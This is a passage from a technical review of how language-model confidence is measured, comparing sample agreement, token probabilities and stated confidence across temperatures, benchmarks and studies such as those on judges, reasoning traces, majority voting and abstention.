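With the old scorer, less accurate models always appeared to have more informative confidence. Cacioli has withdrawn that claim, which depended largely on Mistral. Mistral's long answers made it look like both the least accurate model and the one with the most informative confidence. With the corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence is comes to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions.

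The temperature result held. Accuracy still fell as temperature rose in all four models, although not at every step in Mistral and Gemma. Between *T* = 0.3 and *T* = 1.0, the information in the confidence score varied by only 0.9 percentage points for Mistral, 1.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2.7 for Gemma. It varied by 10.3 points for the base model, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

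That exception fits the account of slips. Instruction-tuned models often put most of their probability on one wording, so a temperature of 1.0 changes few of their answers. A base model spreads its probability more widely and slips more often. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require scoring each model's low-temperature answer alongside its sampled one. The temperature range also matters, since the near-flat results stop at *T* = 1.0, while the March study went up to 2.0.

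The benefit of answering selectively also held. When each model answers only the half of the questions on which its score is highest, accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base model, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Ranking the four models by the size of this gain gave the same order as ranking them by the information measure, a match that would occur by chance one time in 24.

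Gemma gained less partly because it had less room to improve. A perfect score would have added 37 points for Gemma, 42 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 48 for the Llama base model. As a share of that maximum, the gains were 47%, 59% and 55%, so Gemma still comes last, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct moves ahead of the base model.

These results also conflict with *Reliability Under Randomness*, which reports that confidence tracks correctness less closely in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. In Cacioli's data, the base model had the most informative confidence of the four models on TriviaQA. The two studies used different models, and neither tested enough of them to support a general rule.

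The July correction recalculates only the follow-up, so the figures from the March study, including the AUROC increases of 0.07 to 0.15, still rest on the old scorer. At least one of the March conclusions now looks wrong. Cacioli described Mistral as better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct at separating right from wrong answers, with a d_a of 1.97 against 1.39, but the follow-up's corrected values are 1.12 and 1.35. It is harder to tell how the old scorer affected the temperature trend. Cacioli assumed that a question gets the same wordy answer at every temperature, but if answers get longer at higher temperatures, the old scorer would have exaggerated the loss of accuracy. The corrected labels also contain errors, since 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer rejects are right.

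### Stated confidence and sample agreement

Stated confidence and sample agreement respond to temperature in completely different ways.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. For each question, the model read summaries of news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability that the answer was correct. The prompt explained the scoring rule, which penalised confident errors. The model answered each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0.

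As the temperature rose, the average share of answers in the largest group fell from 66% to 30%, while mean stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy stayed within a point of 37% up to about *T* = 1.6, then dropped to 33% at *T* = 2.0, where 8% of the replies had no readable answer. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that the model had become far less sure, a change that didn't appear in its stated probabilities.

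The lowest agreement figures call for some caution. All the correct answers to a question mean the same thing, so they should be in one group, and average accuracy shouldn't exceed average agreement. But at *T* = 2.0, average accuracy was 32.8% and average agreement was 30.1%. The grouping was probably stricter than the marking and separated some answers that differed only in wording. If so, part of the fall in agreement reflects more varied phrasing.

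The stated numbers are informative even though their average is steady. They differ from question to question, and on a slightly different version of the test set they separated right from wrong forecasts with an AUROC of 0.758. A probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations did no better, at 0.756. But the stated numbers were too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The ECE was 0.093 for the stated numbers and 0.044 for the probe.

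An experiment on a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, suggests why temperature barely changes the average stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. Its stated confidence on each question was almost the same as with full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend mainly on the question and little on the reasoning. If so, temperature would have little effect on stated confidence even though it changes the reasoning.

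The model's probabilities before it reasoned also predicted how often its immediate answer was right. Sarfati and colleagues computed these probabilities for the model's leading candidate answers and split the questions into thirds by how evenly the probability was spread. The immediate answer was right on about 54% of the questions where one candidate dominated, 35% in the middle third and 9% where the spread was widest. Reasoning raised accuracy by at most about four percentage points in any third. Skipping reasoning when one candidate was far ahead saved 30 to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Using stated confidence to decide when to skip worked less well.

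### A stated number is also a sample

A model samples the tokens that state its confidence, so asking again can produce a different number. Suppose that after a certain answer a model has a 70% chance of writing "0.9" and a 30% chance of writing "0.5", and treat each number as a single token. The average stated confidence is 0.78 at *T* = 1 and 0.74 at *T* = 2, while near *T* = 0 the model always writes 0.9. If the possible numbers were distributed symmetrically around 0.5, the average would stay the same as the temperature rose, although single replies would vary more. A flat average like the forecaster's can therefore occur even when replies vary a good deal.

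Averaging several replies reduces this noise. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.18 for one stated number and 0.06 for an average of ten. But the average approaches the number the model tends to state, whether or not that number is right. The forecaster's average of 50% was already very precise but still 13 points above the accuracy.

The average can also combine confidences in different answers. If six replies give Paris with a confidence of 0.9 and four give Lyon with a confidence of 0.6, the mean is 0.78. At best, this estimates how often the model's replies to this question are right, not the probability that Paris or Lyon is correct.

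Averages of only a few replies can also be noisy. In a separate experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time and compared the average stated probability across three replies with and without it. They counted a change of more than 0.05 as a large effect, and 460 of 1,303 removals produced one. If the forecaster's numbers varied as much as those in the example, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 0.15 from sampling alone. How many of the 460 changes were noise depends on how much the model's numbers actually varied.

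### Choosing a temperature for agreement

Agreement between repeated samples falls as the temperature rises, so a developer can partly calibrate it by choosing the temperature. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Judges* with judge models, which read two responses to the same request and decide which is better. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 and used the share of repeated verdicts that agreed as the judge's confidence.

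Calibration was worst at *T* = 0. For most judges it was best at about *T* = 0.7 and got worse again above that. In principle, every run at *T* = 0 gives the same verdict, so the judge appears 100% sure of everything and its ECE equals its error rate. A judge that is right 67% of the time, the average on one of the benchmarks, would have an ECE of 0.33. In practice, runs at *T* = 0 can differ. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* traces this to details of the computation, such as how many requests the hardware handles at once and how it rounds numbers.

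The sampling temperature of 0.7 is arbitrary. At that setting, agreement among sampled verdicts was overconfident for the Llama judges and underconfident for the Qwen judges. The same temperature also didn't suit every subject within one model. Qwen 32B judged about 96% of mathematics comparisons and 67% of coding comparisons correctly, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its agreement was 0.29 for mathematics and 0.04 for coding. Because its accuracy in mathematics was so high, the error there must be underconfidence. A lower temperature would correct this but would make the coding verdicts overconfident.

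Radharapu and colleagues found little benefit beyond ten runs, and report that judges tended to become more overconfident as the number of runs grew. This is surprising because small samples exaggerate agreement. When two verdicts are equally likely, the more common one accounts for 69% of five runs on average, but only 57% of thirty. Something else must cause the growing overconfidence, perhaps how accuracy changes when the majority decides.

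In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they used agreement between samples to predict how often a model would answer each question correctly. Going from 5 to 20 samples on TriviaQA reduced the mean squared error from 0.123 to 0.105 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but increased it from 0.127 to 0.141 for gpt-oss-20b. If the most common answer is wrong, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

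### Accuracy over repeated answers

Yang and colleagues wanted to predict a model's expected accuracy on a question, meaning the share of its sampled answers that are correct. This is different from predicting whether a single answer is correct. If a model gets a question right in 60% of samples, a confidence of 0.6 has no error as a prediction of expected accuracy, but it has a mean squared error of 0.24 when measured against single answers. Yang and colleagues proved that the gap between the two errors always equals the variance in correctness across samples. At *T* = 0 the variance is zero, so the two targets are the same.

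Yang and colleagues estimated the expected accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b from 100 samples per question at each of three temperatures. The highest was the developer's recommended setting for each model (0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 respectively), and the others were half and a quarter of it. On TriviaQA, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of exam questions, average accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its value at the recommended setting. They conclude that expected accuracy is stable across temperatures.

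That is true of the averages, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, lowering *T* from 1.0 to 0.25 changed expected accuracy per question by a root mean square of about 14 percentage points. Sampling noise can explain at most a quarter of the squared change. The softmax formula shows how individual accuracies can change while the average stays the same. With two possible answers, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.25 raises an accuracy of 60% to 84% and reduces an accuracy of 40% to 16%.

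Changing the temperature can change how likely a model is to answer a given question correctly, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Yang and colleagues asked each model, before it answered, how likely it was to get the question right. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the mean squared error of these estimates was 0.120 at *T* = 1.0, 0.163 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.186 at *T* = 0.25. After they recalibrated the estimates using training questions, the errors were 0.081, 0.082 and 0.098, so most of the deterioration came from estimates that were too high or too low overall, rather than from how they ranked the questions. A developer who checks stated confidence at one temperature and deploys the model at another may need to recalibrate it, even if the average accuracy is the same at both.

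## Benchmark studies of token probabilities and written reasoning

Most studies of token-probability confidence use a standard benchmark and a single temperature. A model answers a fixed set of questions, and the researchers check whether its more probable answers are right more often. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published an early round of such tests under a title that states their conclusion, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration got worse after it was trained to follow instructions.

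In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 test on open models from five families. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers measured confidence as that letter's share of the total probability on A, B, C and D. Calibration was worse on multi-step and graduate-level questions than on factual recall. In most families, though not Mistral, instruction tuning also made calibration worse, because many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question.

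Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence, which recalibration can repair. They argue that nothing can repair a collapsed score, because differences between very large margins are mostly noise. They didn't test this claim, and it isn't obvious, since margins as different as 8 and 25 can both produce probabilities that round to 1.

### When the reasoning has already named the answer

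Written reasoning can also bias the token probability of an answer. In their preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to test token probabilities and stated confidence against correctness. Their prompts asked for reasoning, then the answer, then the confidence. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model is almost certain to write C on the answer line, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Michael and colleagues moved the comparison to an appendix with a warning about this bias, and ran it only for GPT-4o and two Llama models.

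The probability of an answer to a question is an average over all the reasoning *r* that the model might write:

$$P(A\mid\text{question})=\sum_{r}P(r\mid\text{question})\,P(A\mid\text{question},r)$$

Suppose that in the city question, 70% of a model's reasoning chains favour A and 30% favour B, and that after each chain the model gives the favoured letter a probability of 0.999. The margin is then about 6.9 in every run, including those that end in B, so the 70/30 split is visible only across runs. The final margin comes from the last factor in the formula, so it measures how well the letter fits the text above it.

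Token confidence can saturate almost completely on arithmetic problems. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP (two sets of school word problems) and on GSMHard, a harder set. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, confidence in the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.042, 0.028 and 0.190 on the three sets. These values match the model's error rates of 4.2%, 2.8% and 19.0%, as they would if it were 100% sure of every answer.

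Saturation isn't universal. When Müller and colleagues let reasoning models think before choosing a letter, the probabilities collapsed in gpt-oss and Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning considered several options. The two studies therefore seem to disagree about Qwen3, but they used different versions of it and measured probabilities at different positions in the text. Ma, Schell and colleagues scored a final answer that followed written working, while Müller and colleagues asked for a letter straight after the thinking. If the working in the arithmetic test stated the answer more plainly than the thinking did, that would account for the difference, but nobody has checked.

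*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) contains the most direct measurements of the margin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark 64 times (12,672 samples), reasoning in writing each time. Bahuguna looked at the samples whose answer differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. If the final token reflected doubt about the question, these samples should have had narrow margins.

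Their median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one over the nearest rival letter, and at least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10. Bahuguna had registered in advance thresholds of 15 for the median and 60% for the share, and tested them once, on 69 questions left out of all earlier analysis. The result fits a model that settles on its answer during the reasoning and then copies it out, although the margins alone can't show when it settled.

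The margin still carried a little information across questions. Among correct samples, 82.0% had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). A cut-off at 10, used as a yes-or-no signal, has an AUROC of only 0.53. From the same counts, answers above the cut-off were right about 35% of the time and those below it about 28%. A margin of 10 corresponds to a probability above 0.9999, so these probabilities are useless if read literally. But Müller and colleagues' claim that large margins contain only noise is slightly too strong.

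The small advantage disappeared when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Across the 186 questions that had both, the share of answers with margins above 10 was 1.4 points lower for correct answers, with an interval from −5.0 to +2.1. Wide margins may be slightly more common on questions the model finds easier, but they don't help to choose between two conflicting answers. For comparison, Bahuguna cites another 2026 paper, in which Kumaran found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for the rescaled probabilities of option letters. Kumaran used one answer per question, so these AUROCs measure only discrimination across questions.

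### Margins known only as bounds

Bahuguna's provider returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, and these did not always include two option letters. For a saturated model, the list may contain the letter C followed by four variants of spacing and punctuation. The next most likely option letter is then missing, but its log-probability can't exceed that of the fifth token. If C has a log-probability of 0 and the fifth token has −22, the margin is at least 22.

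Bahuguna measured 12,344 margins exactly and recorded another 261 as lower bounds. The remaining 67 samples had no usable margin, mostly because they contained no readable answer. Assigning the missing letter the fifth token's value and treating the result as exact would understate the margin in some of the cases where the model is most certain. Dropping the 261 lower bounds would remove many of the widest margins.

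The choice made little difference here because it affected only 2% of the samples. Including the bounds as if they were exact changes the gap across questions from 5.9 points to 6.0, and the gap within questions from −1.4 to −1.7. The choice could matter much more if the model were more saturated or the list were shorter. Michael and colleagues faced the same limit with GPT-4o and gave missing options a probability of zero. This works for most calculations with probabilities, but it makes the margin against a missing option infinite.

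### Averaging over the whole trace

One remedy is to use the probabilities of all the tokens in the reasoning. Bahuguna's reasoning chains averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so an average over the whole chain almost entirely measures the text around the answer. In a subsample, the mean entropy per token was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it. Such an average can be informative only if unsound reasoning tends to be less probable text than sound reasoning.

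Ma, Schell and colleagues found some sign of this. When they plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the curves for right and wrong answers started together and then separated, with the average rising for right answers and falling for wrong ones. Across all 15 combinations of model and question set, the plain average over the trace had a lower ECE than the average over the answer tokens:

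| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.175 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

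The improvement is less meaningful than it seems. If Llama-3.2-3B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence over the trace equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 0.89 or 0.90 on all three sets, even though accuracy fell from 82% to 26%. The low ECE on the easy sets seems to arise mainly because ordinary prose has an average token probability near 0.9, which happens to be close to the model's accuracy on those sets.

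Recalibration has a similar weakness. Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted a flexible increasing curve from confidence to accuracy, which cut the answer-token ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. But assigning every answer a confidence of 35%, the model's overall accuracy, would also give a low ECE, as it did for Cacioli's flat model. The fitted curves also transferred badly. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE by 0.458 when applied to that model's answers to the same questions.

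On GSMHard, a method that needs more computation had the lowest ECE for all five models, between 0.028 and 0.188. It keeps the written reasoning fixed, runs the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the answer-token probabilities change. This requires access to the network itself, and Ma, Schell and colleagues had to tune the share switched off for each model and question set.

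### Chain length as a rival explanation

A trace average may also reflect how long the model reasoned. Longer chains are wrong more often, so a score that falls with length will predict errors even if it contains no other useful information. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested this possibility on DeepConf, a published method for choosing among reasoning chains.

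DeepConf scores each token by how sharply the model's prediction peaks, using the 20 most likely candidates:

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the log probabilities of the others are very negative, so the score is high. DeepConf averages the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the chain's confidence.

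Mallappa sampled 16 chains from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for each of 500 mathematics problems. Mallappa calculated the AUROC by comparing right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not affect it. The study excluded chains that ran out of tokens before answering.

| Ranking | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
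| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of chain length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the confidence score and the logarithm of the chain length, then fitted a single slope across all problems to predict the centered score from the centered log length. The AUROCs in the last row use only the part of the score that this fit left unexplained, and both are indistinguishable from chance. A plain average of token confidence over the chain did no better.

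The measure depends on length partly because it takes a minimum. Confidence drifts slowly over thousands of tokens, so a longer chain has more time to reach a low point. As the stretch examined within one MATH500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in its lowest window fell by 0.74. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which keeps their values but removes the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

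The audit shows that, on these problems, someone who already knows a chain's length learns little or nothing more from this score. The score may still reflect uncertainty, because a model that has difficulty with a problem may become less confident and write more as a result. In that case, controlling for length also removes part of the real signal. The evidence is also limited. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong chains, so the interval around 0.486 reaches up to 0.607, and DeepConf's developers reported their gains for much larger models on harder problems. Still, length is trivial to measure, and a confidence score that doesn't outperform it isn't worth computing. Ma, Schell and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include length, so it is unknown how much of their trace signal would remain after controlling for it.

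### Entropy after each step

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured a model's uncertainty before it reached its final answer. Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one chain of reasoning for each of 300 GSM8K problems and divided each chain into steps. After each step, the model completed the solution five times from that point, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five answers.

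In 221 of the chains, entropy never rose from one step to the next by more than a tiny tolerance. These chains were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. The accuracy gap was 34.7 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 33.3 points on the harder MATH-500 problems, where only 27% of chains met the entropy condition. The total fall in entropy did not predict accuracy, perhaps because a model can also converge quickly on a wrong answer.

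The size of the effect is uncertain. Three repeats of the experiment with different random seeds gave gaps of 5.2 to 13.8 points, all well below the original 21.9. The gap on the full GSM8K test was 11.5 points. However, overall accuracy there works out to about 90%, compared with 63% on the first 300 problems, so the conditions must have differed in some other way.

Length matters here too, because a chain with more steps has more chances to break the rule. If entropy had a 10% chance of rising at each step regardless of correctness, 27% of three-step chains and 57% of eight-step chains would break it. To compare the entropy rule with chain length, Zhao ranked the problems by each signal, answered only the top part of the ranking and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs. The entropy rule scored 0.311 and preferring shorter chains scored 0.310, where lower is better and a random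 ranking scores 0.398. The entropy rule did better at one cut-off, with 68.8% accuracy on the 221 answers it kept, against 65.6% for the 221 shortest chains. It also still predicted correctness after Zhao controlled for chain length, question length and agreement among three samples.

Zhao also reports that the ECE of token confidence rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, and describes this as calibration getting worse as reasoning goes on. The rise probably has more to do with chain length than with confidence. The chosen formula put every first-step confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and average confidence stayed nearly constant after that. An ECE of 0.312 then implies an accuracy of about 50% among the chains that had an eighth step, so much of the increase may mean only that long chains are wrong more often.

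The method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, roughly an eighth of the tokens needed to sample 40 complete chains. Agreement among three or five complete chains did slightly better when it covered the same share of questions.

### Agreement on long scientific answers

The formula for *P*(*A*) is a reason to return to complete samples, because agreement across chains estimates the quantity that the final token's probability does not capture. In the largest test, Müller and colleagues' second experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Answers to the GPQA questions averaged about 2,400 tokens. The models answered each prompt ten times, and the researchers applied four confidence measures to the same answers.

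Of the four measures, only agreement in the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence mostly took a few high values, which had little relation to correctness. The probability of "True" was close to 1 for many answers, right or wrong. The fourth measure combined token probabilities after checking whether the alternatives to each token would change the meaning. It was poorly calibrated because it multiplied the confidence of all the tokens, so a response of a thousand tokens at 0.99 each would score only 0.00004.

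That last failure isn't evidence against every trace-level score, because Müller and colleagues left out length-averaged probability, the kind of average that Ma, Schell and colleagues recommend. They excluded it because they said it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but the geometric mean of token probabilities never does.

Müller and colleagues summarise each calibration curve by the correlation between agreement and accuracy, a statistic that also overstates how well agreement predicts accuracy. In the multiple-choice part, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. If eight of ten samples accept an option and two reject it, the eight have an agreement of 0.8 and the two have 0.2, and exactly one of the groups is right. Accuracy at 0.2 is therefore always 100% minus accuracy at 0.8. If majorities of every size were right 70% of the time, the correlation would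 still be about 0.90, even though the size of the majority would not help predict accuracy. The calibration curves are better evidence, and they show accuracy close to agreement across models and question sets. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not predict this for models that reason in writing.

### When majority voting fails

Agreement looks like a much worse sign of correctness in Bahuguna's data. When at least 75% of Qwen's 64 samples gave the same answer, that answer was right on only 52.5% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Llama's overall accuracy was barely above guessing, so agreement among its samples had little knowledge to reflect. The formats also differ, since Bahuguna's models had to pick one of four letters, whereas in Müller and colleagues' version a model that rejected every option would be right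 75% of the time.

High agreement on wrong answers also makes majority voting risky. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote among 64 samples is almost never right. Voting lowered Qwen's expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions and Llama's on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because it improved a great deal on a minority of questions.

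Bahuguna looked for a way to predict which questions should not be put to a vote. Mean token entropy over the chain of thought predicted where voting failed with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama. Deciding when to vote based on entropy or on agreement among a few early samples changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with always voting.

Bahuguna did not build a voting rule from the evidence margin, so it is not yet known whether one would do better. The lack of any difference within questions counts against using margins to pick the best of several conflicting samples. Margins may still help in deciding whether to vote on a question at all. In a side analysis of 127 questions, those with more margins below 2 tended to have lower accuracy (the correlation appears to be −0.26). However, voting isn't necessarily harmful on hard questions, since it can't lower an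 accuracy that is already zero.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can repeat those errors just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. About 60% of their errors came with at least 80% agreement among answers to rewordings of the question, and the two models shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

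## Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities

Most users cannot see a model's token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities in chat models trained on human feedback. Such training can push most of the probability onto one preferred answer. Later studies found that stated confidence is worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

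Both findings can be true, and the 2023 results already contain some of each. Many of the models came without token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer instead. In effect, they compared stated confidence with sample agreement:

| Model | Questions | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | Ranking, agreement | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
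| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

The ranking score is accuracy averaged over larger and larger sets of answers, starting with the most confident. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when more of the answers are right. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in every row, but it ranked answers less well for Claude 1 and Llama-2. Agreement was too high overall, and stated numbers that hardly vary can be better calibrated without ranking answers well, as with Cacioli's flat model.

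Temperature scaling helped agreement less than stated confidence, although it should remove a difference in overall level. For GPT-4 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.201 to 0.084, but the ECE of agreement only from 0.219 to 0.165. Part of the reason may be that when all ten answers are identical, agreement is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower unless the analyst trims it first.

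Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with its own probability, brought its ECE on SciQ down to 0.056. The ranking score fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815, so the extra guesses seem to have lowered the stated probabilities without making them more informative.

### One answer in three contexts

Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities depend on where the experimenter measures the probabilities. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of fixed answers in different contexts and compared them with the confidence the models had stated for those answers. They made 20 comparisons, using five models and four question sets.

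Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token score, computed on the same answers, had an average of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt originally used to generate it. The choice of prompt therefore determined which signal looked better on average. In 8 of the 20 comparisons, it changed which signal scored higher by more than sampling error could explain.

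Which measure had the lower ECE also changed in 8 comparisons, although the token score's average ECE was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308). Token scores were usually below the model's accuracy after the bare question (0.15 on average) and always above it after the original prompt (0.73 on average). A model that is right 70% of the time therefore looks well calibrated after the original prompt, while one that is right 30% of the time looks better calibrated after the bare question.

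Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. With the plain question, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.153 higher than the token score, but with the short-guess instruction the token score led by 0.019. The full prompt, which also asked for a probability, increased that lead to 0.055. When the models chose a letter from a list of options, the prompt never changed which measure had the higher AUROC, so multiple-choice results are less sensitive to the prompt.

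Measuring the token probability of the reference answer can also distort the comparison, because the stated confidence refers to the model's own answer. With the original prompt, this mistake lowered the token score by 0.458 on average and changed the ECE difference by 0.224.

Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt where the system will use it. For a model that decides whether to release its own answer, that is the prompt that produced the answer, and the token score was better on average in that prompt.

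In another test, the models were given answers and wrote only the probability that each was correct. On TriviaQA, they gave the standard form of a correct answer a probability 0.114 higher than another accepted form of it, but only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model. Wording therefore affected the stated probability about twice as much as correctness did. The correct answer received a higher probability than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same probability in 46% and a lower one in 22%, so it won 55% of the comparisons if ties count as half.

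### Ratings and the decision to abstain

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence predicts what the model later does with its answer. The design comes from experiments in which rats judge an odour and then choose whether to wait for a reward.

Each model first answered a question. In a separate request, it received the question and its answer and rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In another request, it received both again and chose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The rating prompt did not mention abstention. The abstention prompt omitted the rating but included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe.

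Four models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Some questions came from SimpleQA, whose short factual questions Kumaran converted to a four-option format, and the rest came from the technical subjects of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The token signal was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate questions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities had been far too high. With two options, a margin of 6 gives a probability of 0.998 before scaling and 0.81 after the margin is divided by 4.1, the temperature for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

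These are the AUROCs for correctness, with the share of answers on which each model later abstained:

| Questions | Model | Phrase rating | Number rating | Token probability | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 15% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 72% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 9% |
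| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 31% |

Token probabilities had a higher AUROC than both ratings in every row. The ratings' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.68, excluding Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of which were 100. Gemma 4 gave no usable phrase rating for about a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions, mostly ones it got wrong, so its AUROCs in that row cover different sets of answers.

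The phrase ratings correlated positively but weakly with calibrated token probabilities (rank correlation between 0.17 and 0.39), so they did not simply duplicate the token evidence.

For each signal, Kumaran then subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting abstention. For phrase ratings the difference was positive in all eight cases, from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. For token probabilities it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and averaged close to zero. Removing the warning from the abstention prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the difference was still larger for phrase ratings than for token probabilities in all eight cases. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand behind its answer.

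### Is abstention just a threshold on confidence?

A positive difference is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose a model states 90% for half its answers and 60% for the other half, is right exactly that often, and abstains on every 60% answer. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and is purely an estimate of correctness. It predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1.0, because the model abstains according to a threshold on it. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many 60% answers are right and some 90% answers are wrong.

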